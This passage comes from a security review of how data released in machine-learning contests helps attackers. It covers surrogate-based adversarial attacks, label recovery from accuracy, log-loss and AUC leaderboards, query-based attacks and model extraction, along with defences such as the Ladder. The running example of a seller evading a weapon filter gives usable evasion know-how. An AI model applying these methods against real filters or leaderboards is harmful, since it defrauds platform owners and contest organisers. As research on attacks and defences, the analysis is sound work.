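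The table shows the correlation between the attacks' success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means the two rose together in a straight line, 0 means they had no linear relationship, and a negative number means one tended to fall as the other rose.

| Image collection | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 categories) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
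| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 categories) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Two of the correlations are unexpectedly not positive, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for them. For the larger collections, at least, attacks were clearly more successful when the attacker had more training images in common with the target. This suggests that held-out data is worth less to an attacker than training data, because an attacker who receives validation images has the target's categories but none of its training images. The correlations do not show how much less it is worth.

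The results also varied more from run to run when the models had fewer categories in common. An attacker who gets only one attempt has less reason to use an attack that succeeds 40 per cent of the time on average if the rate for their particular surrogate could be far lower. Labelled examples from the owner would reduce this uncertainty by revealing at least some of the categories.

An attacker can also reduce the uncertainty without the owner's help. The researchers modified the attack to hide random selections of the surrogate's categories and average the results over 100 selections, so that it could not rely on any single category the target might lack. The number of shared categories then made almost no difference to the attack's success, which fell steadily as the models shared fewer images.

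Adversarial training usually protects a model, but when the researchers applied it to both the surrogate and the target on Mini-ImageNet, the target became less accurate under attack than an ordinary one. The gap grew as the two models shared fewer categories, reaching 5.9 percentage points. An attacker is therefore not always worse off when the surrogate's data matches the target's less closely.

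### Public models instead of released data

The second knife seller has a public model as well as different photographs. Sun and colleagues tested a similar case. They replaced their surrogate, which was trained on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with a network already trained on STL-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten categories. They did not train this network further, and they used only two images from ImageNet's test data.

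| Surrogate | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on 2 ImageNet images | 39.36% |
| Trained from scratch on 1,000 ImageNet images | 17.37% |
| Trained on STL-10, plus 2 ImageNet images | 15.96% |

A network trained on other pictures replaced all but two of the validation images. Presumably, one of the two was the image to alter and the other was the guide image it should resemble. An attacker already has the image to alter and could find a guide image anywhere.

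The result is less striking than it looks. The network trained on STL-10 was a ResNet-50, which is larger than the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet images. It did better against four of the seven targets and worse against three. Much of its advantage came from one target, VGG-19, whose accuracy fell to 6.13 per cent instead of 14.11. Without VGG-19, the averages are nearly equal, at 17.6 and 17.9 per cent. STL-10 is also very similar to ImageNet, because its creators took their pictures from there. The test shows that an attacker can do without the target's own validation data when very similar pictures are public, but not that less similar pictures would also work.

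In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who has no data from the target's owner and trains no models. The attacker downloads public models for the same task, alters an image to fool one of them, and submits it to the target. The attacker cannot refine the image by querying the target repeatedly, either because the owner blocks repeated queries or because a failed attempt has immediate consequences, as it might at a login.

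The researchers combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, for 264 attacks on each of three image collections. Undefended targets got between 80.4 and 96.3 per cent of normal images right, but they got none right under the most successful attack.

A real attacker would not know in advance which of the 264 to choose, but Sitawarin and colleagues argue that a few queries would be enough to find a good one. An attacker in this experiment also benefits from the target's training data without having it, because many public models for these tasks were trained on the same image collections. A knife seller would not get that benefit from any public model, because the marketplace's filter was trained on the company's own photographs.

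Owners can also prepare for attacks from public models. The researchers trained their own target models on images altered with three or four public models. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the best attack from zero to 63 per cent and lowered accuracy on normal images by only about two points. They acknowledge that an attacker who assembled a training set and trained a private surrogate on it might get past this defence. A contest that released labelled examples would supply part of that training set.

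They did not test a private surrogate trained on the marketplace's photographs, however, and it might not help. It might produce much the same kind of attack as a public surrogate, and the defence also worked against attacks it had not trained on, losing at most 7.6 points.

### Choosing a better surrogate

Someone with no data from the owner can still improve an attack by choosing the surrogate carefully. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained models. They used four small surrogates of each kind to alter 2,000 ImageNet images, changing pixel values by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested the altered images on eight larger targets of each kind.

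| Surrogate | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

An adversarially trained surrogate improved the attack by about six points against ordinary targets and by 35 points against adversarially trained ones. Sun and colleagues' attack improved by about 12.5 points when they trained the surrogate on 1,000 images instead of ten. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but choosing the right surrogate can evidently matter as much as having more examples.

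Awad and colleagues published their models, so an attacker can download a suitable surrogate for everyday photographs. For bank transactions or X-rays, the attacker would probably have to train one, which requires data.

### The bank-transaction contest

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest on the kind of data that banks rarely share. The target model predicted from a customer's card transactions whether the customer would default on a loan. Each transaction had a time, amount, currency and code for the type of merchant. The organisers replaced customers' names with numbers and slightly changed the amounts. They say no earlier public dataset of this kind recorded who had defaulted.

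They trained the target, a neural network, on 50,000 customers whose data they kept secret. It appears to have been a stand-in built for the contest. Participants received the following:

| Stage | Data received | Models to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack phase | 7,080 customers with labels, and 4,200 without labels to alter | The original network, with all its parameters |
| First tournament round | 3,552 further customers without labels | Other finalists' models, which they could not see |
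| Second tournament round | 3,467 further customers without labels | Other finalists' models, which they could not see |

An attack could change up to ten transactions per customer, or about 3 per cent of a typical history of 300. The amounts had to stay within the usual range for the type of merchant, since banks often have systems that detect fake transactions.

The organisers measured success by how far the target model's ROC AUC fell. ROC AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

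Fifty-eight participants entered the attack phase and submitted 649 solutions. The best one reduced the score from about 0.69 to about 0.25. At 0.25, the model ranks the two customers the wrong way round three times out of four, which is worse than chance. The organisers estimate that it takes about two weeks to break a model this badly once its parameters are public.

The ten best attackers and ten best defenders went on to the tournament, where each submitted both an attack and a defended model. Attacks on these hidden models lowered the score by only about 0.05 on average, and some had almost no effect.

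Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that hiding the model is the most effective defence. Hiding it clearly helped, but the contest results overstate the effect. The finalists attacked different models from those in the first phase, and these new models were designed to withstand attack. Most of them also used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, instead of a neural network.

The contest also can't show directly how much the released data helped, because every finalist had it, along with the original network. Tests the organisers ran afterwards give a better idea. The table shows the ROC AUC of four models after different attacks.

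| Target | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack made on the original network | Attack made on the winner's boosting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.688 |
| One boosting model | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.604 |
| Two boosting models combined | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.701 |
| Several boosting models with a filter for suspicious transactions | 0.753 | 0.746 | 0.756 | 0.751 |

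The original network was a poor surrogate for the boosting models, since attacks made on it did hardly more damage to them than random changes. The winner of the attack track had built an ensemble of 100 boosting models, presumably trained on the 7,080 labelled customers. Each of these models was considerably less accurate than the original network, yet attacks made on them lowered the score of the single boosting model by 0.138, six times as much as attacks made on the original network did.

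Here, the labelled data was more useful than the parameters of a model of the wrong type, because it let the winner build surrogates of a type that the organisers had not supplied. But the surrogates had to resemble the target. Attacks built on them barely affected the original network, and none of these attacks did much against the model with the filter.

In the same tests, an attack that the organisers made on the single boosting model reduced the pair's score from 0.743 to 0.425. The pair includes that boosting model, so the drop does not by itself show that the attack transfers well between similar models.

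### Why comparisons between attackers mislead

To measure how much released data helps an attacker, an experiment would need to compare two attackers who differ only in the data they have. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that studies often compare attackers who differ in other ways too.

In one case, a new method that used four surrogate models needed an average of 1,242 queries per image, while an older method without surrogates needed 2,317. Reviewers then gave the older method the same four surrogates. They first tried images altered on the surrogates and used queries only for those that failed to transfer, which reduced the older method's average to 117 queries. The new method's apparent advantage came from the surrogates, and the older method made better use of them.

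A study of released data could go wrong in the same way. If one attacker has 1,000 validation images and a public model while the other has neither, researchers may credit the images with a gain that came from the public model. Sun and colleagues' test with STL-10 has a related problem, because both the network and the data changed.

Stopping every attack after the same number of steps can also distort a comparison. One attack in the review succeeded on fewer than 20 per cent of images when the researchers stopped it early, and on nearly 80 per cent when they let it run longer. An attacker preparing a single photograph can leave the computer running overnight. The attacker can tell little from the surrogate about when to stop, because the attack may fool the surrogate almost at once and keep improving against the target long afterwards.

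Easy tests also hide differences. Nearly all the attacks fooled ordinary models almost every time under a generous limit on the changes, but success could drop below 60 per cent when that limit was halved. Released data might therefore seem worthless in a test where every attack succeeds, yet still help an attacker who must make subtle changes or needs the model to give a particular wrong answer.

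Suya and colleagues also sort attacks by how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's and whether there is enough of it to train a good model. A typical contest release would count as very similar but scarce, while photographs from a rival marketplace would be plentiful but only partly similar. They call the second situation perhaps the most relevant in practice, yet none of the 164 attacks they reviewed assumed it. Research had therefore covered the first knife seller's position but almost entirely neglected the second's.

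### Targets for which released data matters most

The evidence partly supports the natural expectation that released data matters most when the target's inputs are private and specialised and few public models exist. Most of the evidence comes from everyday photographs, where released data adds little. The bank contest is the only one of these experiments with data that outsiders could hardly have collected, and it had no comparison group without the data.

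The availability of public data and models for the same task is a better guide to a release's value to an attacker than how specialised its inputs are. Malware is specialised, but an attacker can train a surrogate on the public collection that Demontis and colleagues used, which contains about 120,000 harmless Android apps and 5,000 malicious ones.

| Target | What an attacker can get elsewhere | What the owner's examples would probably add |
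|---|---|---|
| Classifier for everyday photographs | Many accurate models and very similar images | Little, unless the owner has prepared for attacks from public models |
| Face recognition | Public models and large collections of faces | Little for someone who only wants to avoid recognition |
| Malware detector | Large public collections of files | Some, mainly how the owner labels borderline files |
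| Loan-default model | Little public data with the right labels | A lot, if the attacker can guess the type of model |
| Hospital model for judging pain | Photographs of faces, labelled by other definitions of pain | A lot, because the labels show which categories the hospital uses |

The last two rows are the least certain. Even for specialised images, a general public model might be a better starting point than it seems. Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use ImageNet against a medical image classifier, but they found no attack that had tried this. An attacker with good data could still fail against the loan model, as the winner's boosting models did against the original network.

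Labels can make a release useful to an attacker even when the inputs are ordinary. Suppose the marketplace allows kitchen knives and bans hunting knives. Any public image model can recognise a knife, but it has not been trained on this company's rule. A seller could pick out the borderline cases from the 1,000 released photographs and train the surrogate on them and their labels. If the company blocks an account after a single rejected listing, these photographs may be the only way to learn the rule without losing the account.

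## What contest scores and leaderboards reveal

Borderline photographs are most useful to a knife seller if they come with the company's labels, so the marketplace might release its 1,000 photographs but withhold the labels. Contest scores can undo this precaution. When participants predict labels, each score gives some information about the correct answers, and enough scores can reveal all of them. If participants submit attacks instead, the score shows how the target responds to an altered input, which amounts to query access.

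### Recovering labels from an accuracy score

Suppose participants submit a label for each of the 1,000 photographs, and the contest website returns the accuracy, the share of labels that match the company's. A participant first labels every photograph "allowed" and scores 0.900, so the company must have labeled 100 of them "weapon". The participant then changes the first photograph's label to "weapon" and resubmits. The company's label for that photograph is "weapon" if the score rises to 0.901 and "allowed" if it falls to 0.899.

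Checking every photograph this way takes about 1,000 submissions, or 200 days at five a day. Testing photographs in groups is faster when weapons are rare. If the participant changes ten labels and the score falls by 0.010, all ten photographs are allowed.

Rounding to two decimals hides a single change at first, since 0.900 and 0.901 both appear as 0.90. But the participant can relabel photographs as "weapon" until the displayed score drops to 0.89. The true score is then 0.894, so any single change that brings the displayed score back to 0.90 must be correct.

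Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs fewer submissions but offers no certainty. The participant submits many random guesses, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them for each photograph. Each kept guess is only slightly better than chance, but the vote combines their small advantages. With k submissions and n labels, the advantage over chance grows with √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it. The attack still works on rounded scores if the rounding step is at most 1/√n. For 4,000 labels that is about 0.016, so scores with two decimals would be precise enough.

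### Several labels from one log-loss score

Many contests ask for probabilities and score them with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the participant gave to the correct label. Lower scores are better. A log-loss score can reveal more about the correct labels than an accuracy score does, because the participant can choose probabilities that make each photograph affect the score by a different amount.

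Take a test set of three photographs. The participant chooses predictions by their log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of a weapon. Log-odds of 1, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982. If v_i is the log-odds for photograph i, and σ_i is 1 for a weapon and 0 otherwise, the log-loss L over N photographs satisfies

N · L = Σ ln(1 + e^(v_i)) − Σ σ_i · v_i

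The participant knows the first sum, which is 7.458 here. Subtracting 3 · L from it leaves the second sum, a whole number from 0 to 7. Each number can arise in only one way from 1, 2 and 4:

| Log-loss | Decoded number | Photographs that show weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.486 | 0 | None |
| 2.153 | 1 | First |
| 1.819 | 2 | Second |
| 1.486 | 3 | First and second |
| 1.153 | 4 | Third |
| 0.819 | 5 | First and third |
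| 0.486 | 6 | Second and third |
| 0.153 | 7 | All three |

In principle, a participant could extend this to any number of labels by giving a fourth photograph log-odds of 8, a fifth 16 and so on. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that a single score can reveal every label in a test set if numerical precision is unlimited. This holds even if the organiser adds noise, provided the participant knows how large the noise can be.

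### How rounding limits the attack

With 1,000 photographs in the test set, the participant can target three of them and give the others a probability of 0.5, so that each of the others adds the same amount to the total whatever its label. But the score now averages over 1,000 photographs, so the gap between neighbouring results shrinks from 0.333 to 0.001, and rounding to two decimals would hide it.

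The participant can widen the gap by multiplying all the log-odds by the same number. In *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), the same researchers prove that the attack works when the gap is more than twice the largest possible error in the score. However, contests often limit how extreme a prediction can be. Treating any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ as 10⁻¹⁵, for instance, caps the log-odds at about 34.5. For 1,000 photographs, the method can then recover up to 12 labels per submission if the website shows five decimal places, but only two if it shows two. Recovering all 1,000 labels would take 84 submissions in the first case and 500 in the second.

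Aggarwal and colleagues also tried their attacks on an ordinary computer. They recovered the labels of all 25,000 film reviews in one dataset from 5,000 scores, a number they did not try to minimise. The calculation took about 53 milliseconds, but collecting the scores at five submissions a day would take almost three years, so a submission limit would protect this dataset much better than the difficulty of the calculation.

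Noise reduced the number of labels the attack could recover but didn't stop it. In small simulated test sets, one score was enough to recover 12 labels reliably with noise of up to 0.01, eight with noise of up to 0.1 and six with noise of up to 1. Noise of up to 1 is about as large as the score itself and would make a leaderboard useless to honest participants.

Asking for a model instead of a list of predictions may not help either. The researchers built a neural network that ignores its input and outputs numbers chosen by the attacker, and they point out that someone could attach it to an ordinary-looking model.

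### Whitehill's attacks on Kaggle-style contests

In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) carried out a log-loss attack in a real contest. Participants sorted cervical scans into three categories to help choose treatment for women at risk of cancer. In the first stage, Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and reported the log-loss on all 512 test images.

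Whitehill tested four images at a time at first and later six, giving untested images a probability of one third for each category. Six images with three categories allow 729 combinations of labels, and a computer could check which matched the score. Whitehill could not find suitable predictions for seven images at once. After fewer than 100 submissions, Whitehill knew all 512 labels and had a log-loss of 0.00000. Whitehill tied with several others for fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier or even downloading the images.

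The second stage used a larger test set, but leaderboard scores were still based on only the same 512 images, so Whitehill's perfect score lasted about two more weeks. The final ranking covered the whole set, and Whitehill fell to 225th.

More often, the organizers score only a fixed part of the test set and do not reveal which part. Whitehill simulated this with 2,048 test examples, 512 of which counted toward the score, and varied the number of decimal places it was reported to. Guessing would get a third of the labels right.

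| Decimals shown | Labels recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

*Exploiting an Oracle That Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2016) had earlier looked at ROC AUC, the measure used in the bank-transaction contest. In one small example, a participant gives four test items scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the contest reports an AUC of 0.75. That result is possible only if the first and third items are positive and the other two are negative. An AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three sets of labels fit it.

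Inferring test labels from an AUC score does not scale well, because the number of label sets that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test set. A participant with an excellent model can still be certain of the labels of its highest- and lowest-ranked items if they know how many items are positive and how many are negative. With 55 positive and 45 negative items, for example, an AUC of 0.985 means that the top 17 must be positive and the bottom 7 negative. But the participant would probably have guessed those labels correctly anyway.

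Whitehill assumes that no two items get the same score. But if a contest allows ties, the one-at-a-time method works for AUC too. A participant can give one photograph a high score and all the others the same lower score. The AUC is then above 0.5 if that photograph shows a weapon and below 0.5 if it doesn't.

### What recovered labels are worth to an attacker

Whitehill wanted to show that contestants could cheat, and learning the labels is enough for that. Someone who wants to fool a product also needs the inputs. If the marketplace kept the photographs secret too, the scores would give the knife seller only a list of "weapon" and "allowed" labels for pictures the seller had never seen.

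When the inputs are public, recovering the labels produces a labelled dataset. This matters mainly where the owner's rule is hard to guess, as with kitchen knives and hunting knives. The seller then doesn't need all 1,000 labels and could use a few submissions to recover the labels for the borderline photographs.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less. It reports a new score only if it beats the participant's best score so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

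Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a participant's best error rate is 0.10. Submissions with error rates of 0.095 and 0.15 both get the reply 0.10. A submission with 0.083 gets 0.08, because the Ladder rounds to a multiple of the margin. Changing one label in 1,000 shifts the error rate by only 0.001, so the participant usually sees no change in the reply. The displayed error rate can improve only about 100 times before it reaches zero, no matter how many submissions the participant makes.

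The guarantee concerns the gap between the displayed best score and the lowest true error rate among the participant's submissions so far. The true error rate is the one a classifier would have on unlimited new data. For k submissions and n test examples, a suitable margin keeps the gap, with high probability, below a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can push the gap up to a constant times √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. With 4,000 test examples, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 11 per cent. Halving the Ladder's bound takes roughly eight times as many test examples. The Ladder's guarantee limits how misleading the leaderboard can become, but it does not ensure that any particular label stays secret.

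Honest participants would lose little if a contest used the Ladder. Blum and Hardt recalculated the leaderboard of a Kaggle contest on photo quality with a version of the Ladder that uses a statistical test to set its margin. Across 1,785 submissions, the ranking stayed very close to Kaggle's, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant.

Someone with several accounts can weaken the Ladder if it treats each account separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each submission with the existing ranks instead of with the participant's own record, which avoids this problem.

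### The step-forward attack

The Ladder still reveals some information about the test data whenever a score improves. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues exploit this in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), which deals with contests where participants predict a number, such as a patient's memory test score, from many measurements.

The attacker builds one simple model per measurement, submits the models one at a time, and notes which one last improved the displayed score. That model's measurement must have some connection with the hidden answers, even if only by coincidence. The attacker keeps it, builds new models that combine it with each of the remaining measurements, and repeats the process.

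The researchers simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each and used about a third of the patients for the leaderboard. They shuffled the answers to remove any real link to the measurements, so a model's true error should have been about 1. After ten rounds, the Ladder showed an error of about 0.4.

The attack depends on a small test set and unlimited submissions. Ten rounds take 9,955 submissions, or more than five years at five a day. The attack doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's guarantee, which applies to scores between 0 and 1. With 40 test examples and 10,000 submissions, their formula gives an error bound of about 0.69 even before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee is almost useless in a contest this small.

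Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose a version of the Ladder that blurs the reported score by averaging it over random samples drawn with replacement from the leaderboard data. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score, which improves the guarantee from about 1/n^(1/3) to about 1/n^0.4. Hardt also presents another practical attack that distorts the original Ladder but not the noisy version, and notes that the resampling method has no better theoretical guarantee than the original.

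### Overfitting in real contests

These attacks are deliberate, but honest participants can also fit their models to a leaderboard by keeping whatever raises the score. Kaggle makes this measurable because it usually splits the test data into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. If participants have overfitted to the public part, their scores should drop on the private part.

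Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle contests, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, and found little or no overfitting. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had small test sets or public and private parts that contained different kinds of data. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to guard against overfitting.

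*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team repeatedly adjusted its settings to improve its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

Some test sets are also far smaller than the suggested size. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, as an example. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

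The Kaggle results are reassuring about honest participants but can't rule out label theft. A few people who extracted labels would hardly change an average over thousands of submissions, and they wouldn't have to submit the stolen labels as predictions. Someone interested in the company's product could copy the labels and leave the contest.

### Scores on attacks as query access

An attacker who does not have the model's parameters can use a confidence score, like the one in the 2022 face challenge, in place of the gradient.

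Suppose the weapon filter gives a knife photograph a probability of 0.17 of being "allowed". The attacker could make one pixel slightly brighter and see whether the probability rises, but an image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, test random patterns that change every pixel at once. The attacker submits the photograph twice, once with a faint pattern added and once with the same pattern subtracted. If the probabilities are 0.19 and 0.15, adding the pattern helps. If they are 0.16 and 0.17, subtracting it helps a little. Averaging over n patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

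g = (1 / (2nσ)) · Σ [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)] · u_i

Here x is the photograph, u_i is the i-th pattern, σ sets its strength and P is the returned probability. The attacker changes the photograph in the direction of g, estimates g again and repeats. This requires no surrogate model or examples from the owner.

A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker much less information, because most small changes to a picture don't change the answer. The attacker can get around this by starting from a picture the filter already allows and gradually making it look more like the knife. To see which changes are safe, the attacker submits many noisy copies of the current picture. If the filter allows 35 out of 50, the picture gets a makeshift score of 0.7, which the attacker can use instead of a probability, but each score takes 50 queries.

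Ilyas and colleagues measured the difference on an ImageNet classifier. The attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong category while changing each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1.

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top category and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
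| The top category only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack required over 200 times as many queries when the probabilities were withheld. The researchers also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial product that returned scores for only some of its top categories, so incomplete scores from a deployed model can evidently be enough for an attack.

A single score for a whole batch of attacks can also serve as query access. In the 2017 NIPS contest, participants saw only how often their program succeeded over all images and defences. A program could have changed just one image, so that any change in the total came from that image. But with three practice rounds, participants would have learned very little this way.

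### What a cap on queries achieves

A cap on queries can make these attacks fail or cost too much. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai, which charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500 for its filter for sexual images. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 per image if the attacker sees full probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker sees only the top category. The 2018 NIPS contest allowed 1,000 queries per image, far too few for the yes-or-no method in the table.

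However, that method is not always the best available. It targeted one category out of 1,000, while a knife seller needs only one of two answers. Attackers who know the task can also use methods much more effective than random patterns, as Bunzel and Graner did by pasting faces.

A query cap also protects less when the attacker has good surrogate models. In the comparison by Suya and colleagues, these eliminated most of the queries an attack needed. Where no public model exists, released examples could help someone build a surrogate, so an organiser who releases them may need a much lower cap to get the same protection.

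## Copying a model with the help of released examples

An attacker who can query an image filter can use its answers to copy it, which researchers call model extraction. The attacker can then test thousands of altered pictures on the copy in private, or offer the same service without the cost of developing it. Examples released from a contest can help because they are realistic pictures to send to the filter, and the attacker can check the copy against their labels.

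### How extraction works

A copy of the marketplace's filter would take four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a set of photographs.
2. The attacker uploads them and records the filter's answers.
3. The attacker trains a model to give the same answers.
4. The attacker tests this copy on photographs that it did not train on.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, define the two main measures for the last step. If f is the target, g is the copy, and y_i is the correct label of the i-th of N photographs, then

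accuracy = (1/N) · Σ [g(x_i) = y_i]

agreement = (1/N) · Σ [g(x_i) = f(x_i)]

where the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. (Researchers usually call agreement "fidelity".) The two can differ. Suppose the filter and the copy each label 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly but make entirely different mistakes. Both are 95 per cent accurate, yet they agree on only 90 per cent of the photographs. Someone who wants to run a rival service needs accuracy, while someone looking for the filter's blind spots needs agreement.

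### Similar and unrelated queries

In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues tested how the choice of query images affects the copy's accuracy. Their target model classified CIFAR-10 images with 95.5 per cent accuracy. When they queried it with CIFAR-100, which has different categories but is drawn from the same larger collection of photographs, the copy reached 93.5 per cent. With photographs of house numbers it reached at most 66.6 per cent, and with handwritten digits 37.2 per cent.

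A model can be copied with less suitable queries when its task is easier. One target that read house numbers was 96.2 per cent accurate, and a copy trained on its answers to random noise was still over 84 per cent accurate.

The results in *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) are more favourable to an attacker without the right pictures. The researchers built four target models and queried each with its own training images, with photographs from ImageNet, and with photographs from OpenImages, a collection from Flickr. The table shows the accuracy of the targets and the copies.

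| Target's task | Target | Copy from its own training images | Copy from ImageNet | Copy from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 67 kinds of room | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| Five stages of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

Using images of the subjects the target classifies, instead of ImageNet, improved the copies by 2 to 8 percentage points. That is surprisingly little, since ImageNet contains only about 1 per cent of the bird species and none of the stages of eye disease. An attacker can still learn a little about the target from a photograph of something else, because the target returns a probability for every category.

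The comparison overstates how well the unrelated images work, though. The attacker sent 60,000 of them to each target, whereas the targets' own training sets contained between 6,000 and 34,100 images. The targets and copies were also all pretrained on ImageNet. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), describes a follow-up study in which the attack performed well provided both models were pretrained. A target trained from scratch on unusual data might be harder to copy with unrelated images.

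### Copying without any real images

An attacker can also have a computer make up the queries. In the method of Truong and colleagues, a network called a generator turns random numbers z into an image G(z), and both the target and the copy classify it. The copy trains to reduce the difference between their answers, while the generator trains to increase it:

min over the copy, max over the generator, of the average of Σ_k |v_k(G(z)) − s_k(G(z))|

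Here v_k and s_k are the target's and the copy's scores for category k. The generator is therefore trained to produce images on which the copy is still wrong. This training requires the target's gradient, which the attacker has to estimate with extra queries.

This took 2 million queries for the house numbers and 20 million for CIFAR-10. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues later attacked the same CIFAR-10 target with parts of its own training set, so the results are easy to compare. The table also includes the four targets from *Knockoff Nets*.

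| Target | Queries | Number of queries | Copy's accuracy as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A tenth of its training images | About 5,000 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of its training images | About 25,000 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated images | 20 million | 92% |
| House numbers | Generated images | 2 million | 99% |
| Four targets in *Knockoff Nets* | Their own training images | 6,000 to 34,100, if each was sent once | 92–105% |
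| Four targets in *Knockoff Nets* | ImageNet photographs | 60,000 | 82–96% |

For copying a CIFAR-10 model, 25,000 suitable images were more useful than 20 million generated ones. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of commercial image recognition at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, so submitting the suitable images would cost $25 to $50 and submitting the generated ones $20,000 to $40,000. Shafran and colleagues estimate that paying people to label all of CIFAR-10 would cost $2,000 to $2,400, so an attacker with only generated images would do better to pay for the labels and train a model on them.

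In the CIFAR-10 experiments, an attacker with 1 per cent of the training images, or about 500, improved the copy by up to 50 per cent by adding other queries. An attacker with half of the training images, or 25,000, gained at most 1.4 per cent from doing so. A contest that releases 1,000 photographs is much closer to the first case, so the release would work best for an attacker who also queried the model with pictures from a rival marketplace.

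These attackers had images from the target's training set, which a contest would not normally release. Shafran and colleagues think other images from the same source could work equally well, but they did not test this.

Suitable images are more useful to an attacker if the owner gives misleading answers to unfamiliar inputs. Shafran and colleagues modified their targets to return plausible but false answers whenever the original model was unsure. Attackers who relied on outside images couldn't tell which answers were false, and mostly did about as well as, or worse than, they would have without sending those images.

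### Growing a few examples into many

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed far fewer real images because they wanted a surrogate for making adversarial examples, not an accurate copy. They started with about 100 handwritten digits, asked the target to label them, and trained a first rough copy. They then made a new image from each old one:

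x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ g_c(x))

Here c is the label the target gave x, g_c is the copy's probability for that label, and λ is the step size. Each pixel changes in the direction that most affects the copy's answer, so the target's label for the new image should be informative. The attacker sends the new images to the target, retrains the copy on the whole set, and repeats. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

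The researchers also measured how much the choice of starting images mattered. Their target was a model hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers. One set of starting images contained 150 images from the test portion of MNIST, the dataset that had supplied the target's training data. The other contained 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop's trackpad.

| Starting images | Copy's accuracy after six rounds | Altered images that fooled the target |
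|---|---|---|
| 150 from MNIST's test set | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn by hand | 67.00% | 78.72% |

This comparison is close to the one that matters for a contest, because the test images were held-out data from the target's own source. They made the copy 14 points more accurate but improved the attack by only 5.5 points, and the extra 50 images may account for part of that gain. For someone who only wants to fool a simple classifier, hand-drawn images would have worked nearly as well as leaked ones.

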